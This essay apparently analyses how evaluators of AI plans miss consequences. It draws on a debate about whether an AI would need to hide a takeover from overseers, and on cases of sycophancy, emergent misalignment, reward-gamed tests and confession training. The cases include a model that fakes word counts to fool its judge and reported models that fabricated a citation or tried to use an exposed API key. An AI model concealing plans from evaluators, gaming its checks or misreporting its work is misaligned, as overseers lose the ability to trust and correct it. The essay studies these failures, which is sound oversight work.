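But the same reward encourages the critic to find fault with good plans, as William_S acknowledged. Suppose one plan in ten is bad, and the critic talks the evaluator out of 90% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. Half of the rejected plans are then bad. If the critic also talks the evaluator out of 90% of the good plans, only one rejected plan in ten is bad, which is no better than rejecting plans at random. William_S would use debate or a similar method to help evaluators tell sound criticism from unsound. He also accepted that some consequences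 might be too complicated for a critic to explain well enough to earn the reward. He called this "hard but potentially tractable", which seems fair. Even so, having a critic means that the evaluator need not always know in advance what to ask.

It also depends heavily on how well people can judge what an AI tells them. Wentworth is pessimistic about this in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He compares people who delegate to AI with the client in a comic video who wants an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent. Such a client can't tell a real expert from a confident fool, and often can't tell afterwards that the job has gone wrong, so trial and error doesn't help. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle whenever people delegate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves.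 But he expects a client who understands somewhat more to do better, and he advises anyone hoping to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment.

A later reviewer of that post found its points relevant but complained that they don't fully engage with the main reason for optimism, which is that understanding an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argued, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer still saw two problems with training an AI to explain itself well. We can't easily test whether the training carries over to a subject we don't understand, and a reckless lab could ask its AI for advice and still act recklessly.

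In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces his differences with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the vault example, to this question. His best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, in some sense. If they were, delegation would be generally viable. But checking a solution can be much easier than inventing it and still be too hard for the person checking.

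An evaluator can confirm that a generator can be turned into a bomb by investigating that one possibility, but to confirm that it has no serious drawbacks, they would have to rule out every possible one, including those nobody has thought of. William_S's critic leaves the evaluator with the easier task, provided it finds the drawback and the evaluator can follow its explanation.

Mathematics is unusual in letting people verify a whole piece of work while understanding very little of it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof runs to hundreds of pages, but the computer checks every step, so a person has to confirm only that the short statement at the top expresses the intended theorem. That check still matters, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is, the piece warns,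 "worse than no proof at all". It is manageable because the statement is short, whereas nobody could write down everything they want from a fusion generator in a line or two.

### Whether dangerous plans need concealment

Few people in the thread denied that evaluators overlook things. Shlegeris made the narrower objection that they would be unlikely to overlook an AI seizing power, because they would be looking for it. He argued that the most obvious reason for them to miss it is that the AI is stopping them from noticing, which requires it to think about what they will notice. If he is right, evaluators can look for signs of concealment, which nearly all routes to disaster would share, without having to foresee every route. He granted that a powerful enough AI could seize power without concealment, much as people can build a house on top of an ant colony without considering how the ants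 might resist, but he thought this much less likely.

Wentworth called this "definitely my crux", the point on which his view depends. He expected AI to be so much more capable than people that it could mostly ignore them, and thought the gap needn't be very large. To explain why, he imagined himself in a political dispute with a few dozen people whose IQs are around 85. They hold a meeting or two and perhaps a small protest. He learns how the relevant office works, reads the law, identifies the one or two officials he needs to convince, and goes to see them. The officials never see the protest, because the protesters don't know who the officials are. He doesn't need to hide anything from the protesters, because they wouldn't recognise the decisive moves if they saw them.

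The analogy shows how people can miss something important without anyone deceiving them. But an evaluator with the power to reject a plan is in the position of the officials rather than the protesters, and Wentworth gives the officials a lot of thought because his whole strategy depends on what will convince them. An AI that needs approval would have a similar reason to think about its evaluators, which suggests it would give them more thought than builders gave the chaff flower. That isn't necessarily deception, since someone can try to persuade an official with only true statements.

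Another commenter objected that people are more dangerous than ants. If an AI set up a server farm and began deploying nanotechnology factories, people could attack it with nuclear weapons, unless it had already disempowered them. Even when humans can easily subdue a powerful animal, they have to think about the animal first. Wentworth answered that someone building a dam doesn't have to think about the bears in the valley, because the bears won't understand why their forest is flooding. People might realise something was wrong, but he doubted they would know the cause or where to aim. The commenter wondered why the AI's plan would be so hard to understand if the AI wasn't trying to hide it. A planner that took no account of people would presumably just build the server farm.

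Kaj Sotala thought it would be odd for an AI to plan to take over the world without considering people at some point, given how much influence they have and how useful they could be to it. Wentworth agreed that an AI might well want to work with people, but he doubted that they would resist much. People would certainly object if it tried to replace the president, but he thought it would care more about controlling practical outcomes that most people don't keep track of, which it could do without appearing to take over.

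Rohin Shah gave a more general reason to expect concealment. As long as an AI runs on computers that people oversee and can switch off, many of the easiest ways to get what it wants would reveal its aims. Asking for more resources, for example, might do so. If the AI instead chooses harder plans that reveal nothing, the most likely reason is that people would otherwise notice and turn it off. Harmful plans that go unnoticed without any attempt at concealment should therefore be rare. He thought this was true even of very intelligent AIs, because the argument depends on which plans are available rather than how clever the AI is. He had more sympathy for Wentworth's view if the AI was loose on the internet, running on computers that nobody was watching.

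Shah considered that an AI might have such good habits of thought that the revealing plans never occur to it. But he expected training to have produced those habits because revealing plans get AIs shut down. He hoped the people overseeing the training would notice, though he accepted that they might not.

The evaluator's own decisions can have a similar effect. Suppose an AI draws up 1,000 plans without considering what people will notice. A hundred are harmful, and the checks reveal the harm in 90. The evaluator rejects those 90 and approves the other 910, ten of which are harmful. These ten all have harms the checks missed, but only because the evaluator rejected the plans whose harms were revealed. Looking for signs of concealment wouldn't have caught them. The example also gives Shah some support, since the checks cut the share of harmful plans from 10% to about 1%. Whether that is good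 enough depends on what the remaining ten plans do.

Donald Hobson doubted that a capable AI would overlook the effects of its plans. He expected a superhuman AI to be very good at tracking consequences, so if it considered removing all the oxygen, it would list the death of humanity as a side effect. Wentworth's entire reply was "Lazy data structures." In programming, a lazy data structure computes each of its values only when something needs it. An AI could likewise be capable of working out that people would die but never do the calculation, if its decision didn't depend on the answer. Hobson countered that human extinction would affect the AI's goals in many ways, so the AI would have to consider it, unless it had a very general rule of thumb that made this unnecessary.

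Hobson may well be right about large consequences, since an AI would plan badly if it didn't consider that everyone who runs its power stations would disappear. But an AI can predict a harm without giving it any weight in its plans, and the evaluator still has to ask about it. Hobson expected the list of side effects to include many things that no human would ever consider, so an evaluator who asked for the full list might have trouble finding the entry that mattered.

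The main disagreement is therefore over the second premise, specifically how bad the consequences that nobody asks about could be. The generator story doesn't require an AI that seizes power or hides anything, and Shlegeris and Shah could accept it without giving up their objections. They doubt that an AI could cause a catastrophe through effects that nobody asks about without trying to hide them. Wentworth thinks it could, even if it were only slightly more capable than people. Shah's argument seems stronger while people can still inspect an AI's plans and switch it off, but it is less reassuring about harms that don't require the AI to overcome anyone's resistance. The argument can justify looking hard for signs of concealment, but evaluators will need another way to find those harms.

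## Ways a consequence can be missed, with real cases

People miss consequences for different reasons, and what fixes one kind of miss may do nothing for another. Wentworth's inventor could have published his dangerous design in at least four ways:

- **Nobody conceives of the consequence.** In the original story, the inventor never thinks of bombs.
- **Somebody conceives of it, but nobody checks.** He wonders about bombs, assumes that nothing built in a garage could be that dangerous, and doesn't ask.
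- **A weak signal appears, but the evaluator overrules it.** A friend says that something about the plans bothers her. She can't say what, and all his questions have had good answers, so he goes ahead.
- **A check exists, but it measures something narrower.** He asks whether the generator could explode, gets a truthful no, and considers the matter of bombs settled.

More imagination would have helped only the inventor who never thought of bombs. The others needed to ask, to take the friend seriously, or to ask a better question. Real cases rarely fit just one of these descriptions, partly because people in an organisation know different things.

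### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, since people tend to like being agreed with.

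The automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings and usage. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those remarks against the good test results and chose to release the update.

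The idea of testing for sycophancy already existed, so more imagination would have added little. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A similar test would probably have helped OpenAI, but only if a bad score could stop a release. At the time, OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It might have used a sycophancy score the same way, especially if an A/B test was favourable.

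The A/B test measured only whether people liked the model and came back to it, and flattery can improve both. The good result was therefore weak evidence against sycophancy, and sycophancy may even have caused it.

Accounts differ on how vague the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report a more specific warning. They write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If that is right, the company overruled people who had already identified the problem. On either account, paying more attention to the people who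 raised concerns would have helped.

OpenAI's next decision suggests that better information might not always have changed the verdict. The company went back to a late-March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic, and kept it as the default to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI knew about this flaw and accepted it, so this wasn't a failure of coverage.

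OpenAI knew much less about the effects on vulnerable people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. But about five years earlier Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, had asked an OpenAI model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and had sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

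OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

### The goblins

OpenAI's GPT-5 models developed a habit that nobody could reasonably have put on a list of things to test. They kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT:

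1. OpenAI trained the Nerdy style with a reward signal that turned out to favour creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it later audited, the signal gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs for the same problem.
2. The model used these words more often. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them.
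3. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples in later training, which can reinforce a habit like this one. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins among the training examples for GPT-5.5.

People noticed GPT-5.1 mentioning goblins before any metric showed it. After the model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem especially alarming.

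A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger rise in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to stop it mentioning the creatures.

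No metric counted goblins, but there is probably a deeper reason the tests didn't detect the problem. Most checks judge one response at a time, and a single goblin can be harmless or even charming. The problem was how often goblins appeared across a very large number of responses. If every response passes, a model that mentions goblins in one answer out of ten gets the same score as one that mentions them in one out of ten thousand.

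Thinking of verbal tics in general could have helped, since comparing word counts between versions doesn't require anyone to guess the word. Following up the figures from November might also have led OpenAI to the reward before GPT-5.5 began training. But the company knew those figures and dismissed them, so it may well have released GPT-5.1 even if it had known about the goblins beforehand. The goblins did little harm, but it is more worrying that a reward meant for one personality changed the model's behaviour everywhere. The same could presumably happen with a worse habit that is harder to spot than a word.

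### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a much nastier example of narrow training with broad effects. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes praised Nazis, recommended that humans be enslaved by AI, or suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

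They then varied the training data to find the cause. When the assistant gave secure code in response to almost identical requests, the misbehaviour nearly disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the user asked for insecure code, for example for a class on computer security. The misbehaviour therefore seems to come from something like deceiving an unsuspecting user, rather than from writing code, even insecure code.

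Owain Evans, who leads the nonprofit Truthful AI and was the paper's last author, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the researchers discovered the effect "by accident". They had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was fair, but also rated its own alignment at 40. Betley told his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, but it refused. The model gave alarming answers only when the researchers moved on to innocent questions, such as what to do when bored.

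The model refused to explain how to make napalm, which is the sort of thing safety tests look for. An evaluator who had stopped there would have had a correct result, but the question would have been too narrow.

Before publishing its results on emergent misalignment, the team asked AI safety researchers who didn't know the outcome to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the researchers rated the real results "highly surprising". In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this a little survey and says he isn't aware of any theory that predicted the effect. After publication, a number of people on Twitter said they had expected it. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks most of them were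 misremembering what they had believed.

This is the best-documented case here of a consequence nobody conceived of. People had imagined malicious AI before, but they hadn't imagined that training on insecure code would produce it. A broad set of questions, put to every model after any further training, might have caught the problem without anyone predicting the cause. The researchers caught it by following up a weak signal, the low self-rating, which could easily have meant nothing. Evans was sceptical of the first strange answers too, because he suspected that the training had simply broken the model.

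Evaluators can also easily miss the effect by asking the wrong questions or testing the wrong model. The well-known figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the researchers selected after seeing interesting results. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. Stopping training earlier usually prevented it while preserving most of what the model had learned about the task. Training on other data, such as bad medical advice, can cause the effect in smaller models too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, and that measured rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same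 answers.

Something similar has happened outside deliberate experiments. Laboratories train "helpful-only" models, which answer even dangerous requests, to find out what a model could do without safeguards. Evans told 80,000 Hours that some of Anthropic's had become somewhat malicious, which the company had not intended and did not realise while using them. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* also found emergent misalignment in some existing helpful-only models. A developer who trains a model to comply with harmful requests will naturally check whether it complies, but may not think to check what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

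### Patches that pass the tests

Maintainers were already known to care about more than whether code works, but automated tests measure something narrower than what they want. METR's study of 296 AI-written patches gives some idea of the size of this gap. On average, the tests passed about 24 percentage points more of the agents' work than the maintainers would have merged.

To adjust for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. Without the adjustment, the gap is about 35 points. The adjustment is useful because we would otherwise blame the tests for disagreements among people.

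METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. This matters because reviewers can be harder on AI's work. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers said how willing they would be to accept changes that had already passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 were less willing to accept AI's work than a human's, and 21 were more willing. The paper treats such differences as upper bounds, partly because the question about AI always came second.

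The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the original problem. More tests might have caught some of the broken code, and programs can check formatting. But judging whether code will be easy to maintain is partly subjective, so somebody may still have to read it. Heeding a vague sense that something was off wouldn't have helped, because nobody reads the patches when an automated benchmark scores them.

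METR's earlier *Research Update* suggests that passing the tests may be a very weak indicator of these other qualities. METR staff reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Documentation was missing or inadequate in three of the four patches that passed the tests, compared with 89% of those that failed. Formatting problems were about equally common in both groups. Four patches are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern is what we would expect if the tests don't check documentation or formatting.

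Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than any in METR's comparisons, scored 13.4% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a June 2026 benchmark of whether maintainers would merge a change. That was the highest score. It suggests the gap hadn't closed by then, at least on very difficult tasks, but it doesn't measure how often maintainers would reject ordinary work by current models.

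### Software that its operator couldn't inspect

A maintainer can read a patch, but a person who approves AI-written software may not be able to. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used AI agents to build a system for a healthcare practice that handled scheduling, payroll and help with taking notes. She approved each feature before agents built it, other agents reviewed the code, and she tried the result in a private copy of the system before releasing it.

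This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. She couldn't see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had finished, so she relied on software to tell her. Ferris and Bonilla, who used two interviews and six months of project records, found that this software failed in several ways:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
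- One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned results. If 20 checks out of 100 had never run and the other 80 had passed, it would have shown 100%.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the system.

In the backup case, the operator had thought about losing data and had checks in place, but she needed to check the outcome itself, for example by restoring a backup to see if it worked. More imagination or a longer list would not have fixed the problem. The silent audit was in one respect worse than no audit, because it gave false reassurance. The automatic repair shows that acting on every signal can also do harm, since the signal was wrong and the repair went ahead without anyone consulting a person.

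The case also includes a rare attempt to measure coverage against lists that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. Of 84 items drawn from established security guidance, the existing checks covered 69, or 82%. That is impressive for an operator without formal training, although the AI models may have learned from the same public guidance. But this count shows only which subjects have a check, and the failures came from checks that existed but didn't work. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator said, and she deliberately recreated a fault to confirm that the relevant test failed.

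It is only one project, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that her methods led to fewer defects. Her reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agents that wrote the code, so both may have had the same blind spots.

### Hindsight and selective reporting

We know how these cases turned out, which makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's testers were right that the GPT-4o update felt off, but we don't know how many earlier updates also felt off to somebody and turned out fine. If testers have doubts about most updates, a rule of always heeding them would block most updates. To judge that rule, we would need their remarks on every release, recorded before anyone knew the outcome. The survey on emergent misalignment is valuable because the team collected the answers before the respondents could learn the result.

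Hindsight also affects how we classify a miss, because we can describe almost any failure broadly enough that somebody foresaw it or narrowly enough that nobody did. By 2020, people at OpenAI had thought of the danger that a chatbot could harm vulnerable users, but perhaps nobody had foreseen that a new reward from thumbs-up ratings would tip one particular update into flattery. A fairer standard is whether the idea was specific enough beforehand to suggest a check. Sycophancy clearly meets that standard, since a competitor had already built a check for it. "Narrow training might have strange effects" probably doesn't, because it gives an evaluator little idea of where to look.

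Selective reporting is harder to correct for. A case can be published only if somebody eventually noticed it, so the record leaves out every consequence that nobody conceived of and nobody has yet detected. Consequences that are quick, visible or funny are also more likely to be reported. So we can't use these five cases to estimate how common each kind of miss is, and consequences that nobody conceives of are probably more common than they appear.

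Companies also choose which failures to explain, often under pressure. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI published its account after people found the instruction in Codex and began discussing it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out a voluntary system for disclosing such behaviour more regularly, beginning with six reports from the previous six months. Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, lists among them a model that made up a citation and one that tried to use an exposed API key, a credential for a computer service. OpenAI intends to publish reports soon after it observes the behaviour, even if it hasn't explained or fixed it. That should reduce the bias towards failures with tidy explanations, but the reports will still leave out failures that nobody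 noticed.

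## Whether one general question could cover everything

An evaluator who can't think of every danger could try asking one question broad enough to cover them all. In Buck Shlegeris's version, the evaluator asks whether people would be happy with the results of the AI's plan. If we assume for now that the AI answers truthfully, the only difficulty is choosing what to ask.

In principle, one question is enough. Let V(x) again be the verdict the evaluator would reach on plan x if they knew all its consequences, and let the question be "What is V(x)?" Any two plans with the same answer deserve the same verdict, so this question gives full coverage by the earlier definition, even though the evaluator learns none of the consequences. But somebody has to put V(x) into words, and the AI has to understand those words as the evaluator meant them.

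### Asking whether we will be happy

People can be happy with an outcome because they never notice what is wrong with it. Suppose Wentworth's generator emitted something that shortened everyone's life by a month, and nobody ever traced the loss to the generator. The truthful answer to "Will we be happy with the outcome?" would still be yes.

People can also be happy because the plan has changed what they want. Christiano and colleagues imagine a man who watches a ten-second advert by a brilliant marketer who only wants more paperclips. Five years later he decides that paperclips are great and spends much of his time making them, and he finds nothing wrong when he looks back over how he reached that conclusion. An AI that searches for plans people will be happy with might find it much easier to change the people than to get them what they originally wanted. Christiano and colleagues would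 therefore have an outcome judged by people who don't live through it, so that making those who do easier to please doesn't improve the score.

The answer can also be true but too coarse. If there is a 95% chance that nobody ever turns the generator into a bomb, "very probably" may be an accurate reply, and the inventor might well publish. But he would also need to ask how bad the other 5% could be.

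### Asking what we would think if we knew more

The question "Would we object if we knew what you know?" covers harms that people never notice, because the imagined people know about them. It also covers the advert, as long as "we" means people who haven't seen it yet.

But nobody has ever known everything a powerful AI knows, so the AI has to imagine such a person and predict their judgement. That judgement may depend on the order in which they learn the facts, how long they have to think and who explains things to them. Someone who learned how an abattoir produced their dinner might refuse to eat it. Their refusal could be a considered moral judgement or a disgust that would be gone the next day, and the question doesn't determine which should count. Some judgements may also need ideas that people don't have yet. Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an alien form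 of life matters morally.

It would also be hard to train an AI to answer this question. People can grade its answers only when they already know everything relevant, and then they don't need the AI's help. In other cases, they can't become the imagined person to find out whether the AI was right. Even a correct answer may not be very useful by itself. An inventor told only that he would object doesn't know whether to change the design, keep it secret or give up on it.

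### Asking for a list

Asking the AI to "list the ten effects we would most want to hear about" leaves the verdict to the evaluator, so the AI only has to predict which facts would matter to people, not what they would conclude. It can be useful even if it does this fairly badly. Suppose a plan has 1,000 effects and one of them should change the verdict. A random list of ten would include that effect 1% of the time. An AI that could tell the effect belonged in the top ten, but not where it ranked, would include it every time.

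The AI still needs to rank effects by human values, and the evaluator can't easily tell whether the eleventh effect was worse than the first ten. They could ask for ten more, and continue until the entries became trivial. That would catch small errors in the ranking but not large ones. If the AI saw no reason for people to care about oxygen, its loss might be ranked 600th, long after a reasonable evaluator had stopped reading.

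A general question can miss effects that matter only in combination. No one would list a single mention of a goblin as an important effect, even if many mentions together would be one. The wording also matters, because asking what people most want to hear may bring back only good news. "Which effects would be most likely to make us reject this plan?" is probably better, although a critic that answers it will raise objections to good plans too.

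### Narrow questions and wiser people

Christiano and colleagues would rather not ask a general question at all. The natural approach, they say, would be to ask the AI how good an action's consequences are. But they are trying to achieve only narrow elicitation, which gives true answers to unambiguous questions that people already understand, and this question is far beyond it. They suggest asking narrow questions about people instead, and leaving the harder judgements to those people:

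1. The evaluator compares people who could take over their decisions, usually versions of themselves a day later, after different actions by the AI. One version may have missed a meal, for example, while the other got fed. The evaluator picks a favourite.
2. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn, then whom the next person would pick, and so on for many steps.
3. The AI chooses its action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

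The evaluator judges only what happens over about 24 hours, but people later in the chain have had time to grow wiser and can judge the distant future. Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict those people's opinions in any detail. They hope it will recognize that people want to stay safe and keep their options open, and will leave other decisions until people have worked out what they want.

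This could help Wentworth's inventor. He would probably see little difference between himself a day after publishing the plans and himself a day after keeping them private. But someone much later in the chain may know what people did with the plans. If the AI predicts that this person would wish the inventor had kept the plans private, it has a reason not to help him publish, even though he never thought of bombs. The method still works only if the AI foresees the bomb and someone in the chain eventually learns of it and minds.

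The proposal assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complicated plans. Small errors could also build up as each person chooses the next. Christiano and colleagues consider this risk reasonable and more or less unavoidable, because people already make daily choices that affect who they become. Their point is fair, but ordinary life doesn't usually include an AI that can find the choices that lead people furthest astray.

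The paperclip advert is a harder case because narrow questions wouldn't reveal it. Its effect on the viewer looks like chance to him. Christiano and colleagues propose relying on the fact that successful manipulation is rare unless somebody chooses their actions very carefully. The viewer could have seen any of many adverts, and beforehand he had no strong preference among them. In nearly all of those possible futures, he thinks a world devoted to paperclips would be pretty bad. The AI could therefore use his average conclusion across futures that look equally good to him now, without anyone having to identify the manipulation or even know that it happened.

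Christiano and colleagues also describe a case where averaging gives the wrong result. If people can think clearly only in roughly the air they are used to, and most other mixtures of gases slowly drive them mad, an average over many possible atmospheres would favour the conclusions of people who had gone mad. The researchers would add a preference for familiar conditions, and they call the overall approach their current best guess. The approach requires the AI to say what people would have thought in futures that never happen, which may be an open problem even if narrow elicitation works.

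Paul Christiano set a more demanding standard in 2019, in his work on *informed oversight* and *ascription universality*. Informed oversight requires an overseer to know everything that the system it oversees knows. Ascription universality extends this to any computation the overseer might examine, under any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to that computation. An overseer that met this standard wouldn't need to think of bombs, because it would already know whatever GPT-N knew about them. But a person could hardly meet it alone when GPT-N knows far more than they do. The overseer would have to be an AI, or a person with a lot of AI help, and the person who makes the final decision would still need to learn the important parts from the overseer.

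### Honest and forthright

Even the best general question helps only if someone remembers to ask it, whereas a forthright AI volunteers what the listener would want to know. An honest AI may leave things out as long as what it says is true. People can check honesty one statement at a time, at least in principle, but to check forthrightness they would have to compare what the AI volunteered with everything it knew. A forthright AI also has to decide which few effects matter to people, just as it would if they asked for a list of ten effects.

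OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contains elements of both ideas. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Read literally, that might not require GPT-N to mention the bomb. Harm minimisation includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's own actions, but the inventor, not GPT-N, published the plans.

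Another passage in OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, comes closer. It tells the model to think about how someone would react to "overlooked consequences", to relevant facts or to a chance to reflect. OpenAI's example is someone who might regret sending an angry email. The bomb is an overlooked consequence, so a model that followed this passage would probably mention it. But the Spec says only that the model "can" raise such things "when appropriate", which leaves a lot to the model's judgement.

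According to the same passage, the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. So the model may consider whether people would object if they knew more, but it should use the answer to decide what to tell them and leave the choice to them. This seems sensible, because a wrong prediction then wastes a moment of the user's attention but doesn't take the decision away from them.

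The revision also moved a rule about controlling and communicating side effects from root level, the highest, to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports an assessment from Claude Opus that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. An inventor could presumably tell the model to stop mentioning side effects, and would then have to think to ask about them himself.

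Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Forthrightness may suit Anthropic's approach better, since no rule can list in advance everything worth volunteering. But the passage on overlooked consequences isn't such a list either, and neither document can guarantee how a model will behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that models should also make errors and risks visible under the new Spec, and quotes OpenAI as saying that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

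### Training a model to confess

OpenAI had already tested something close to a general question. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. After the model has answered, a system message (an instruction that doesn't come from the user) asks it for a confession containing:

- all the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied
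- an analysis of whether it satisfied each of them
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

Whoever requests the confession doesn't have to supply any checks, because the model writes its own. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

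In one example, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model doesn't keep to these lengths, but it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which can fool a judge that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reports that the counts are wrong.

A model could also try to fool the judge of its confession, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. To maximise its reward, it should cheat. When it confesses, it could try to trick the judge as well, perhaps with another 50% chance of success. But it knows how it cheated and can show the judge, so an honest confession will probably succeed more than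 half the time.

The researchers tested this by training a model on word-count tasks, with the same weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the judge about its answers, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. Meanwhile, the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted to nearly every failure. This is encouraging because neither reward came from a judge that could reliably count words. But many consequences of a plan are harder to confirm than a wrong word count, even after somebody points them out.

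### What the confessions missed

OpenAI also tested the model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from its training tasks. On average, the probability that the model both failed to comply and didn't confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all runs, so the share of failures that the model concealed or overlooked must be higher. That share would be 8.8% if the model failed to comply in half the runs, and 22% if it failed in a fifth of them. It also presumably varies a good deal between kinds of misbehaviour.

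False confessions seem to be a smaller problem. Barak and colleagues found that when no misbehaviour had occurred, even the untrained model usually said so or didn't raise the subject, and training changed this relatively little. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed a specific objective because of the misbehaviour, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened.

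That is useful, but the model may not have become more honest. A model that says it is unsure may really be unsure, and training may have taught it to check its work more thoroughly. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, but not necessarily to lie about it afterwards. To find out whether this training makes a dishonest model honest, researchers would need to start with a model that lies in its confessions and see whether the training stops it from lying.

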